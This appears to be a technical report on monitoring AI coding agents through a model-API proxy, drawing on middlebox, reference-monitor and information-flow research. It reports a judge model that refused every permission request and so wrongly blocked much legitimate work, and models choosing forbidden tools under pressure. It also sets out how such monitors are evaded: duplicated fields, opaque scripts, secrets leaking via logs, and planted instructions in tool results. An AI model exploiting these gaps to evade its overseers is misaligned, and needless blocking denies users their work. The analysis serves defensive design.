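The monitor may handle a protocol incompletely, a problem that more careful programming solves. For instance, internet hosts can split a packet into fragments, which the receiver reassembles. In 1998, two researchers tested four commercial detection systems and found that none reassembled the fragments correctly, so an attacker could hide an attack just by splitting it.

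Programming the monitor more carefully doesn't help when receivers treat the same packets differently. Suppose an attacker sends four letters of text, one per packet, and sends each packet twice, with a different letter the second time. Some systems keep the first copy of each packet and others keep the second. The receiver might end up with "nice" or with "root", the name of the administrator's account, and the monitor can't determine which without information about the receiver's software. It may also be unable to determine which packets arrive, because each packet has a limit on how many hops it can travel and can expire between the monitor and the receiver.

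Their remedy is a normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that removes ambiguities before the data reaches either the monitor or the receiver. If it overwrites every later copy with the first one it received, both get "noct" and the attack fails. Handley and colleagues worked through the internet protocols field by field and found more than 70 such corrections. Some of them break legitimate uses. For example, raising every low hop limit ensures that packets arrive but disables `traceroute`, a diagnostic tool that depends on packets expiring along the way.

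The model-API proxy has all three problems. Its analysis is incomplete when its parser doesn't recognise a new content type, as discussed earlier. Receivers can differ when a tool call's arguments contain the field `command` twice. The JSON format doesn't settle what a program should do with a repeated field, so the proxy might check one value while the harness runs the other. The proxy can normalise this fairly easily by rejecting repeated fields. It also can't determine whether the harness will run a tool call it has passed on, because the developer may refuse permission.

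After the harness parses the message, the shell also interprets the command, and then `git` interprets its own part. If the billing agent asks for a plain `git push`, the destination depends on repository settings that the proxy may never have received, and normalising the message can't supply them. The proxy could refuse the short form and require the agent to name the branch, but like the normalisation that breaks `traceroute`, this would block a legitimate use.

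Monitoring on the receiving machine would avoid this difficulty entirely, because a monitor there can see how the machine interprets its traffic. Handley and colleagues acknowledge this option but set it aside because it would give up the main advantage of network monitoring, which is that a few devices can cover an entire site cheaply. Organisations choose a proxy over a separate control on each laptop for much the same reason.

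When a network monitor restarts, it loses the beginning of every open connection, including what the two ends agreed there. An attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can count on such a restart. A proxy has an advantage if it can recover the earlier conversation after a restart from the history repeated in later requests.

### How middleboxes slowed new protocols

Middleboxes also made the internet harder to change. A device that drops what it doesn't recognise will drop a new version of a protocol, and the people at the two ends may not know the device is there. Engineers call this ossification. The designers of Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths at once, expected the work to take a few months, but it took about four years, partly because they had to allow for all the ways middleboxes might interfere.

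TLS 1.3 got past middleboxes by looking like an earlier version. As de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot describe, a client requesting version 1.3 gives 1.2 as its highest version in the usual field and lists the versions it really supports in an extension. It also sends a random session identifier so that the connection resembles the resumption of an older one. Browsers go further with ECH by adding a dummy version of its extension to connections that don't use it, so that a middlebox can't block ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic. In Firefox's data, Hajda and colleagues counted over 60 billion connections a day with the dummy and about 180 million with real ECH.

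Older versions of TLS offered a key exchange that let anyone with the server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic, and some companies that ran middleboxes relied on this for monitoring. TLS 1.3 removed this key exchange over the objections of industry participants. In response, the banking industry promoted a rival standard that kept interception possible, Enterprise TLS, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed.

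*Challenges in Network Management of Encrypted Traffic* (2018) attributes much of the trouble to making middleboxes invisible to the endpoints. Invisible middleboxes are easy to install because the endpoints don't have to change, but the endpoints then can't adapt to them. The paper proposes that a middlebox should act only openly, and only where the security policies of both endpoints permit it. A configured API proxy comes close to meeting this standard. The harness has the proxy's address, and Anthropic publishes instructions for connecting Claude Code through one, although the provider can't necessarily tell that an individual request came through a proxy.

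Ossification is a smaller danger for such a proxy. If it rejects a new type of content, the organisation's own developers lose a feature and know whom to complain to. They may well complain often. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), MCP and similar protocols change faster than new versions are released of Envoy, a common open-source proxy for traffic between services. Frequent complaints will tempt an administrator to let unknown content through.

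### Inspection without decryption

Several designs try to let a middlebox inspect traffic without seeing all of it. In the best known, BlindBox, the sender transmits its data twice, once over ordinary TLS and once in a form that the middlebox can search without decrypting it. The middlebox holds its keywords in a matching encrypted form and compares them with the searchable copy. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) explains that BlindBox can apply the kinds of rules that virus scanners and parental filters use. One version lets the middlebox decrypt the whole packet, but only after it has found a suspicious string.

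Setup adds more overhead than the doubled traffic, because each session has its own key and the middlebox can't begin until all its rules are encrypted under that key. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes* (2021) lists later designs, including PrivDPI, which makes the prepared rules reusable, and ShieldBox, which runs the middlebox inside protected hardware. Attested API proxies have since used the same hardware approach. Fully homomorphic encryption would in principle allow any computation on encrypted data, but in 2019 it was still orders of magnitude too slow.

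Zero-knowledge middleboxes require the client to prove that its encrypted message obeys a given rule, for example that the site name the client is looking up isn't on a blocklist. The client encrypts the message as usual and attaches a mathematical proof, which the middlebox checks without learning anything else about the text. To produce the proof, the client runs a calculation that covers both the encryption and the rule, which takes far more computation than sending the message. Someone also has to write the rule as a fixed calculation beforehand.

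For the billing agent, a BlindBox-style keyword search could look for the database password in outgoing requests without revealing the rest of the code to the proxy's operator. It would miss the password if a program had encoded it differently. It also couldn't judge whether a command is a reasonable way to fix a test, and a proof that a large language model had judged the command acceptable would take vastly more computation than a proof about a blocklist. These designs also need new software in the harness, and BlindBox needs it at the provider too, whereas an ordinary proxy needs only a changed address. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot compared the TLS variants on 27 criteria and concluded that the general-purpose ones were not well suited to any of the 19 uses for plaintext in their study. An organisation that runs its own proxy and already has the right to read its developers'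 API traffic would gain little from any of these designs, but one that sends its traffic through someone else's router has more reason to consider them.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* argues that the networking field has already built the necessary mechanisms, "only for a different entity". This is largely right for controls on destinations. A firewall rule that lets a laptop reach only the code server works the same whether a person or an agent typed the command. But the old mechanisms are harder to apply to the new dangers the paper lists, which include benign oversharing, where an agent passes on more than the recipient needs. A firewall can't detect that, because the destination is permitted and the data contains no forbidden string. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that agents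 need filtering at the application level as well as the network level. A messaging service, for instance, has the same address whether an agent is writing to a colleague or a stranger.

Conventional proxies are poorly equipped to monitor AI agents. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes Envoy as unable to read prompts or interpret tool calls, because it routes requests by their headers and not their bodies. Engineers can extend the standard product to get past this limit, as Sasidharan and colleagues did for PayPal's Envoy-based gateway by adding modules that process each reply inside the proxy. A single reply can arrive in thousands of pieces, and sending each one to another server would have been too slow.

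A proxy that reads the body has an advantage over most earlier middleboxes, because the provider's format labels the parts of the body. A device that searches packets for `git push origin main` would raise an alarm when the developer writes "never run git push origin main" or when the agent opens a manual that explains the command. A model-API proxy can search only the tool calls in the reply. This removes most false alarms, but the agent might still cause one by using a shell command to add the developer's warning to the project's guidelines.

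For much of the rest, the proxy has to interpret ordinary language. The sample rule that rejects every prompt containing "credit card" would stop a developer from asking for a fix to the payment page, but it would let through a list of card numbers that doesn't include the phrase. An instruction to copy a file to an outside server could come from the developer or from an attacker who planted it in a bug report. The labels often show whether the text came from the developer or from a tool, but the bug report may also contain instructions that the developer wants the agent to follow.

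Normalisation doesn't help here. Handley and colleagues' normaliser could overwrite a duplicated packet because a correct TCP connection never needs two conflicting versions of the same data. English has no specification like TCP's. Two models may interpret the same sentence differently, so a model that the proxy uses as a judge can wrongly predict how the agent's model will act on it. Rewriting the sentence to remove the ambiguity would change the agent's instructions.

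## Which rules can be decided from API traffic

The second premise is that the requests and replies are enough to determine whether the agent breaks a rule. Whether this is true depends on the rule. Decades before anyone ran an AI agent, computer scientists studied the more general problem of which rules a monitor can enforce on an untrusted program by watching what it does.

### The reference monitor

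In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem. The panel assumed that a malicious user already had a legitimate account and could run any program. The defence therefore had to be part of whatever controls programs while they run. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

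Anderson requires that nobody can tamper with such a mechanism, that every reference goes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. If it were too large for that, nobody could establish that it meets the first two requirements.

The study applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register kept each program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check switched off. The operating system didn't qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely and several teams had already broken into it.

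A model-API proxy does better than GCOS III on some of this:

| Requirement | How a model-API proxy measures up |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | Fairly well against programs on the laptop, if the proxy runs on another machine |
| Every reference goes through it | At best for model calls; the laptop opens files, starts processes and pushes code without it |
| Small enough to test completely | Possible for a parser with a few fixed rules, but not for a language model that acts as judge |

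The second requirement causes the most trouble. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper adds that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A proxy uses such a scheme if it passes `./scripts/check.sh` today because it approved the same command last week. The colleague's new line has changed what the script does since then.

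So the proxy is a reference monitor for messages, but the three rules for the billing agent are about pushes, commits and data. The proxy can enforce those rules to the extent that the messages are reliable evidence of what happens on the laptop.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. The monitor can keep a record of everything the program has done so far, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most operating system access checks are monitors of this kind.

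A rule has to meet three conditions before such a monitor can enforce it:

1. The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule has already done so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. If σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first i steps and τ is any continuation, the definition is:

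```
If σ breaks the rule, then there is some i such that
σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the rule, for every τ.
```

"Never push to the main branch" is a safety property, because a single step violates it and no later step can undo the violation. "The agent must eventually run the tests" is not, because an agent that hasn't run them yet could still do so next. Schneider gives a similar example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the service is delivered, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

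A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the forbidden step and its input corresponds to what the program does. Schneider's rule about sending messages, for instance, works only if someone has identified every way the program can send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

A model-API proxy observes messages, but the steps it is meant to control happen on the laptop. If the colleague in the `check.sh` case had never added the line that pushes to main, the agent would still have asked for the same script and the harness would still have reported `42 passed`. The messages would have been identical, but the run would not have broken the rule. A proxy that has only the messages must treat both runs alike, so it will either let the forbidden push through or block a harmless test run.

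The same comparison works for any rule. If two runs can have identical messages and only one of them breaks the rule, no proxy can tell from those messages whether the rule was broken. For the push rule, whether a proxy can tell depends on the command. `git push origin main` is enough to show a violation, but a plain `git push` or the name of a script usually isn't.

### Tests before commits

The second rule depends on the order of events. Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control, where permission depends on past events, as an example of a policy that Schneider's monitors can enforce. Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton is always in one of several states, and each allowed step of the program either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one. If the automaton has no move for the next step, the monitor stops the program.

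The rule first needs a more exact wording, since tests that ran last week or failed shouldn't count. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, which presents a tool for enforcing agents' rules in the operating system, translate a version of it from a real project. In their translation, the agent may commit only if the test command has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. Two states are enough for this:

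```
                       tests pass
              +--------------------------+
              |                          v
 start --> UNTESTED                   TESTED
              ^                          |
              +--------------------------+
               file changes or tests fail

 In UNTESTED: a commit has no move, so the monitor stops it.
 In TESTED:   a commit is allowed and leaves the state as it is.
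```

The failed-test arrow is slightly stricter than their version, in which an earlier success still counts if no source file has changed since. For the billing agent's six tool calls, a proxy that ran this automaton would go through these states:

| Tool call | Reported result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Run `pytest` | 1 failed, 41 passed | Untested |
| Read `src/invoice.py` | Text of the file | Untested |
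| Edit `src/invoice.py` | File changed | Untested |
| Run `pytest` | 42 passed | Tested |
| Commit | Commit recorded | Tested |
| Push to `fix-invoice-total` | Branch uploaded | Tested |

The proxy has to infer the most important event, that the tests passed, from reported text containing `42 passed`. The operating system can read the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The proxy gets that number only if the harness includes it in the result.

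The proxy may also miss an event that should move the automaton back to Untested. If the developer saves a change in an editor just after the tests pass, the proxy's automaton stays in Tested and allows a commit of untested code.

One reply can also contain several tool calls. If the model requests the tests and the commit together, the proxy has to decide whether to allow the commit before any test result exists. It could forward only the test call and make the agent request the commit again. The proxy doesn't need the result when the shell command itself enforces the rule. `pytest && git commit` always satisfies the rule because the shell runs the commit only if the tests succeed, whereas `pytest; git commit` runs the commit either way. A proxy that parses shell commands can tell the two apart before anything runs.

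The proxy is still useful for the tests rule. The most likely violation is that an agent forgets to run the tests or ignores a failure, and either is usually clear from the messages. The inference is less reliable when other programs change the files, and even less reliable if the agent has some reason to make the output look right.

### A proxy that rewrites replies

Schneider's monitor can only stop a run, but a proxy can also remove a tool call from a reply, replace it or add another. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, classify monitors by such powers. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. A proxy that rewrites replies resembles an edit automaton whose actions are tool calls.

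They call a monitor effective only if it is sound and transparent. Soundness means everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule. Transparency means a run that already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning. Without the transparency requirement, a proxy that blocked every reply would count as effective.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* proves that monitors called edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. Security researchers had commonly believed that no monitor could, whatever it did in response to a violation. One of the paper's examples is a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while falsely reporting to the program that they succeeded. When the program performs the audit, it satisfies the rule, and the monitor carries out the actions it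 held back. If the audit never happens, those actions never take effect, much like the changes in an unfinished database transaction.

A proxy can do this within a single reply by holding all the tool calls until it has read the last one. It can't easily do it across replies, because the model needs the result of one step to choose the next. To hold back the edit to `src/invoice.py`, the proxy would have to invent a result for the edit and then the output of tests on a file that hadn't changed. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same limit with email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message and wait for the answer before deciding whether to send it.

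Insertion could be more practical. When the agent asks to commit in the Untested state, the proxy could replace the commit with a test run, so the tests would run even if the model never asked for them. But the harness would then report the result of a tool call that the model never made. The proxy would have to reconcile the harness's history with the model's in every later request, and newer models already restrict changes to past tool results.

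Being able to edit traffic gives the proxy no more evidence. Ligatti and colleagues list situations in which their monitors fail, including when a rule depends on a fact hidden from the monitor and when the monitor can't observe an action. Both apply to `check.sh`.

### Why the secrets rule is harder

The secrets rule lets a program read data and then restricts where the data may go. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and wrote that computer systems that did it were rare and incomplete. ADEPT, one of the few, tracked the classification of everything a program had read and gave the program's output the highest of those classifications.

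Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gives the classic account of the difficulty. A customer wants to use a service program written by someone else, and has to give it confidential data. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Confinement means running the program so that it can't. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

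| Channel | Lampson's example | For the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the owner can read later | A log file that another program uploads |
| Legitimate | The bill, which the owner must receive | A permitted push, since a commit can contain any text |
| Covert, meaning never intended for communication | The program's effect on the speed of the machine | The timing of its network connections |

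A leak, unlike a wrong answer from a service, generally leaves the customer with no evidence, as Lampson points out. An organisation therefore can't wait for complaints to find out whether its controls work.

His simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. A coding agent couldn't do its job that way. The more practical version is transitive, so any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. On the laptop this would cover `pytest`, whatever `pytest` starts, and so on. A proxy on the model connection can't impose this rule, because those programs run without any further message to the model.

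According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. An organisation that wants to keep a database password out of a pushed commit can probably leave covert channels for last.

Information flow also fails Schneider's first condition, because a monitor can't judge it from one run. Suppose a program reads the password and sends "yes" to an outside server if the password contains a digit, and "no" if it doesn't. A monitor watching a run that sends "no" sees a harmless-looking word. The word reveals something about the password only because a password with a digit would have produced "yes", and the monitor can't learn that from this run.

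Real monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider's example of a security automaton forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. This rule also needs only two states, and it stops the program in the last paragraph before it can send either word. But it stops many harmless runs too. The billing tests read the secrets file, so after the first test run the agent could no longer push its fix, and the harness couldn't send its next request to the model.

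A less drastic rule has to follow the data. Zheng and colleagues attach labels to processes, files and network connections, and pass them on when one affects another. A process that reads the secrets file gets a label, any file it then writes gets the label too, and so does the next process to read that file. The operating system can then refuse a connection from a labelled process. Suppose the billing tests write a debug log that happens to include the database settings, and the agent commits all new files:

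| On the laptop | What now carries the label | In the API messages |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest` reads the secrets file | The test process | `pytest` |
| The tests write a debug log | The log file | Nothing |
| `git` adds the log to a commit | The `git` process and the repository | The commit command |
| `git` connects to the code server | The connection, which breaks the rule | The push command |

In this run, the password is being sent to the code server but has never appeared in a request or a reply. The messages could have been the same if the debug log had left out the password. Searching the messages for the password can work when the agent prints the file, but here it finds nothing whether or not the log contains the password.

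Label tracking can mark too much, because labels follow whole processes and files. A log would get a label even if it didn't contain the password. Zheng and colleagues concede that labels can accumulate until ordinary work becomes impossible, and suggest starting a fresh process to clear inherited labels.

The API traffic is better evidence when the secret passes through the model. Once the agent has opened the secrets file with a tool call, anything the model writes could depend on the password. The proxy could then label the whole conversation and refuse later tool calls that send data outside. Existing tools track labels inside the agent loop in a similar way. According to Zheng and colleagues, these tools catch forbidden flows at the API boundary but miss data that leaves through a subprocess.

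### What rules projects actually write

The same paper surveys the rules that software projects give their agents. The researchers collected the CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md files, which hold standing instructions for coding agents, from 64 popular public repositories as they stood on 23 May 2026. They split the files into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or put a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

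Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human annotators checked a sample of 100. Each policy went into the first category that fitted it. The categories reflect what an operating system can observe, and the survey didn't test proxies, so the last column here is an inference from what API messages contain.

| What it takes to check the policy | Share | Example from the survey | Evidence in API traffic (inferred) |
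|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | Often good, because the explanation is in the replies |
| Inspecting file contents | 38% | "Prefer const over let." | Good for edits made by tool call, poor for files that a program generates |
| Matching one system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." | Good for explicit commands, none for what scripts do |
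| Relating several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." | Partial, because the order is visible but success is only reported |

The secrets rule appears almost word for word in the survey's last category. Rules in that category are a minority, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. An organisation that checks only single commands will therefore probably leave some of its own rules unenforced.

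The proxy and the operating system can decide different rules. An operating system can't decide the 17% in the first row because it can't tell whether an explanation came before a change. The proxy receives the explanation and the change together, but it may not be able to judge the explanation well.

The proxy may have a second advantage in working out what a rule refers to, because API requests often include the context the rule depends on. Of the 1,127 policies that an operating system could observe in principle, only 26.4% were self-contained, with every command and path spelled out. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the "full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, as in a ban on updating dependencies without approval. Among policies that relate several events, 95% needed project or task context. An approval that the developer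 types, such as "yes, update the library", appears in the traffic, but one given by clicking a button in the harness may not.

The repositories are mostly recent AI-agent projects, selected partly for their popularity. A bank's private rules for agents would probably cover secrets and production systems more and code style less, so a larger share of them might be hard to decide from messages.

### Making more rules decidable

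An organisation can make rules easier to decide from API traffic by limiting what the agent can ask for. Anderson's panel concluded that no commercial computer of its day could be secure against users who wrote their own programs. But it thought the same machines could run a secure query system, as long as users could only make queries and couldn't do general programming.

A shell lets an agent run arbitrary code. The organisation could replace it with a few narrow tools, such as `run_tests`, `commit` and `push_branch`. The only argument to `push_branch` would be a branch name, so a request with the name `fix-invoice-total` would show exactly where the push goes, provided the tool does what its description says. `run_tests` remains a weak point, because the code it runs can still read the secrets file or start `git`.

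Without new tools, the proxy could apply what Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults and refuse everything it has no positive reason to permit. It would then reject `./scripts/check.sh` because it can't determine what the script does. If it applied this rule strictly, it would also reject `pytest`, and the billing agent could no longer test its fix.

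## How a proxy blocks, and how often it errs

A usable proxy has to let nearly all commands through, stop the few that break a rule, and decide before the harness runs them. A proxy that refuses `pytest` because the test files could contain any code would stop most forbidden pushes, but users would turn it off. The third premise is that real software can meet these requirements when the messages contain the evidence.

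### Interrupting a streamed reply

Providers usually stream a reply as a series of small events, so that the user can read along. When the billing agent pushes its fix, the proxy might receive this:

```
text        All tests pass. Pushing the fix.
tool call   id c6, name shell
arguments   {"command": "git push ori
arguments   gin main
arguments   -invoice-fix", "workdir": "/work/billing"}
end of tool call
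```

After the fourth event, the command looks like a push to the main branch. The fifth event shows that the branch is `main-invoice-fix`, which the agent may push to. The proxy can't apply the push rule until it has the whole tool call.

AgentGuard's *llmproxy* (2026), an open-source proxy for OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, handles a stream in five steps:

1. It passes ordinary text to the harness as the text arrives.
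2. From the first fragment of a tool call onward, it holds back every event.
3. When the provider marks the call as complete, it joins the fragments and parses the arguments.
4. It looks up the tool's category (a tool named `bash` counts as `shell`) and sends the call to a separate policy server.
5. If the server allows the call, the proxy releases the held events byte for byte. Otherwise it discards them and writes a refusal in their place.

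Holding a tool call adds little delay beyond the time for the check, because the harness can't run half a command. It does use memory. By default, AgentGuard holds at most 1 MiB per stream and refuses any tool call that exceeds this, so an agent can't write a very large file in one call, whatever the file contains.

The proxy releases the original bytes because changing them can break clients. LangWatch's *Streaming*, the documentation of another gateway, warns that coding tools parse the fragments of a tool call as they arrive, and that reformatting the stream causes failures. The format of a refusal can also cause problems. AgentGuard's developers dropped one format because it made clients hang, and the proxy now writes the refusal as ordinary text from the model.

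A reply with no tool call ends the billing agent's job, so a text refusal from the proxy would stop the agent and the developer would have to restart it. Claude Code's permission check runs in the harness and can return a denial as the result of the tool call, so the model can try something else. A proxy could send the same kind of result to the provider and pass only the model's next reply to the harness, but the harness's history would then be missing the blocked tool call.

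Referring a call to a person is even harder, because the person may take hours to answer. When a call needs approval, AgentGuard ends the exchange with a refusal. Its May 2026 version has a field for an approved retry, but the developers had left the retry mechanism for a later release.

Rewriting works best for data. Sasidharan and colleagues describe how PayPal's gateway, for some uses, replaces personal or payment details in a request with realistic substitutes of the same format, then puts the originals back into the reply. For the billing agent, this method could hide the database password from the model provider, and the command the model writes would still work once the gateway restored the password. The gateway would have to recognise the password first, and PayPal's detector is more accurate for some kinds of data than for others.

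### Text that has already gone out

A proxy that releases text before the reply is complete may find a problem too late. Cisco's DefenseClaw holds the first 1,024 bytes of text by default and scans them before releasing them, then scans again each time the text grows by 500 characters. If a later scan finds something forbidden, the proxy can end the stream, but the harness already has the earlier text and may have shown it to the user. These scans use only fixed patterns, because a model judge would be too slow to run on each piece.

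The proxy could instead hold the entire reply. According to WSO2's *streaming responses*, the company's gateway buffers the whole reply if even one policy needs it complete, so the client receives nothing until the model has finished generating.

For the billing agent's three rules, releasing text early is mostly harmless, because the harness runs tool calls, not prose. It is less safe with models that write their tool calls inside the message text, between tags. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) tested one such model and needed a special parser for it. A proxy without such a parser would treat the command as prose and stream it straight to the harness.

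### The cost of supporting many formats

Each provider has its own event format, so AgentGuard needs separate assemblers for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. PayPal's gateway lets a client written for one provider use another provider's model by translating each format to and from one internal representation. With five formats, this takes five converters, while translating directly from each format to every other would take 20.

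The gateway still has to handle differences between providers. Google's Gemini attaches a signature to each tool call and requires it back on the next turn, but some agents drop fields they don't recognise. PayPal's engineers therefore encode the signature in the tool call's identifier, which every client has to return. When a provider adds a request field, a test blocks the next build of the gateway until someone decides how to handle the field. The gateway and its control and identity services come to about 52,000 lines of code, plus 35,000 lines of tests for the part written in Go.

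*LLM-Stream* (2026), an IETF draft proposal, would define a single streaming format for all providers. If providers adopted it, intermediaries could support one format instead of many.

Speed is less of a problem. In a benchmark at more than 2,200 requests a second, PayPal's gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and at most 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. These figures cover the path to the provider, including authentication and routing, but not translation of the streamed reply or any judgement about what an agent's command would do.

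### When the check itself fails

The policy server may crash, time out or return nonsense. A proxy that then blocks the call fails closed, and one that lets it through fails open. PayPal's gateway does both, depending on which part breaks:

| What breaks | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that checks access | Rejects the request |
| The check for sensitive data | Does not send the request |
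| The service that collects metrics | Carries on as normal |
| An update to the policies | Keeps using the last good version |

Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a rule which silently stops applying during an outage "is not a rule", while an outage in the metrics should never stop traffic. AgentGuard also fails closed by default, and it denies any tool whose name it doesn't recognise unless the operator writes a rule for it. When a proxy fails closed, every agent behind it loses its tools if the policy server goes down, and the administrator will be under pressure to switch to failing open.

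A model used as a judge can routinely fail to return a verdict. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the model behind Claude Code's permission checker with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. The number of forbidden actions that got through fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. This apparent gain in safety came entirely from refusals, because the stronger model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal to answer as a block. In another set of 224 actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

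An organisation can avoid the choice by reviewing the log afterwards instead of blocking. Reviewers can then use slower judges and see the whole job. This works for harm that someone can undo, such as a commit on the wrong branch. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, the share that ended in harm fell from 72% to 35%. On a second set, which included leaked credentials, 21.2% ended in harm, against 19.7% with no control. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the impossibility of recalling a credential once it has been sent. The secrets rule therefore needs a check before the agent acts.

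Review also helps before blocking begins. PayPal first runs new spending limits in shadow mode, where the gateway works out what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. To learn how often the proxy errs, someone has to label a sample of calls as harmful or harmless. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that neither a block rate nor a count of disagreements between an old policy and a new one is an error rate.

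### Fixed rules and a small model

Sidik and Rokach's safety router is a model-API proxy that combines rules with a model. It sits between OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and a program that serves models. It waits for the model's reply, checks each tool call and removes the ones it blocks.

The rule stage takes 0.1 milliseconds. It always blocks three tools, including the one that runs shell commands (`exec`), and searches arguments for dangerous patterns, such as a path to stored login keys or a command that deletes everything in a folder. Calls that pass the rules go to a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on 273 labelled examples. A few tools the researchers considered safe, such as `read`, skip the model. The paper gives the model's latency as about 800 milliseconds in one place and 2,094 in another.

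In a test with 400 benign and 100 adversarial tasks, the router intercepted 447 tool calls and blocked 26.2% of them, or about 117. These included all 70 `exec` calls, because the router bans `exec` outright. The same ban would stop the billing agent from running its tests. About 39 of the blocks involved neither `exec` nor the tool for starting further agents. In about 22 of those, the small model mistakenly blocked a harmless file write. Sidik and Rokach attribute the mistakes to the training examples, 95% of which were calls that should be blocked. The model's perfect score in an earlier test was based on 11 cases.

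Of the 100 adversarial tasks, the router blocked 38 and the agent's own model refused 54, so more than half of the protection came from the model rather than the router. The other 8 passed without producing a dangerous call.

The router did much worse on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without the router and in 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool results, whereas the router checks tool calls. This explanation is incomplete, because a planted instruction generally does its damage through a tool call, and the router received those calls too. The calls used permitted tools with ordinary-looking arguments, and neither the rules nor the small model had been built to flag them.

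Other tests of fixed rules give mixed results, mostly because the rules differ in breadth. In *Parallax* (2026), the rule stage wrongly blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained to spot planted instructions in text blocked 14 of the 50 when applied to every type of action, because file writes and emails look nothing like its training data. In *StepShield* (2026), a set of patterns caught 86% of rogue behaviour but flagged 78% of harmless cases. A model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and flagged 5.6% of harmless cases.

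### Permission lists

A permission list names the only tools an agent may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares writing such a list into the model's instructions with enforcing it in an MCP tool gateway, which is not a model-API proxy. When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway reads the agent's role from a signed token and lists only the tools for that role. It checks again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model names one that wasn't on the list.

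Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to step outside its role. In one, an analytics agent gets a message from someone who says they are the chief financial officer and demands a refund. The figures are the shares of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, list in the instructions | Tools filtered by the gateway |
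|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't there. The other columns probably overstate the danger, because the test forced the model to choose a tool every time. In a follow-up, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 99% of the requests both with the list in its instructions and with the filter. Qwen declined only 35% with the list and 86% with the filter. All three models are small, and newer ones may follow a written list better, but an organisation can't assume that every model its agents use will do so.

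A model-API proxy could apply the same method by deleting tools from the `tools` field of each request and rejecting any calls to them. The gateway's check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, so delay is not an obstacle. But a list of tool names doesn't distinguish between shell commands, so the method would help with the billing agent only if the organisation had replaced the shell with narrower tools.

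### Model judges

A language model can judge a shell command in the context of the task, which patterns and lists cannot do. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the permission checkers inside coding agents. These checkers run in the harness, but they receive much the same text as a proxy would.

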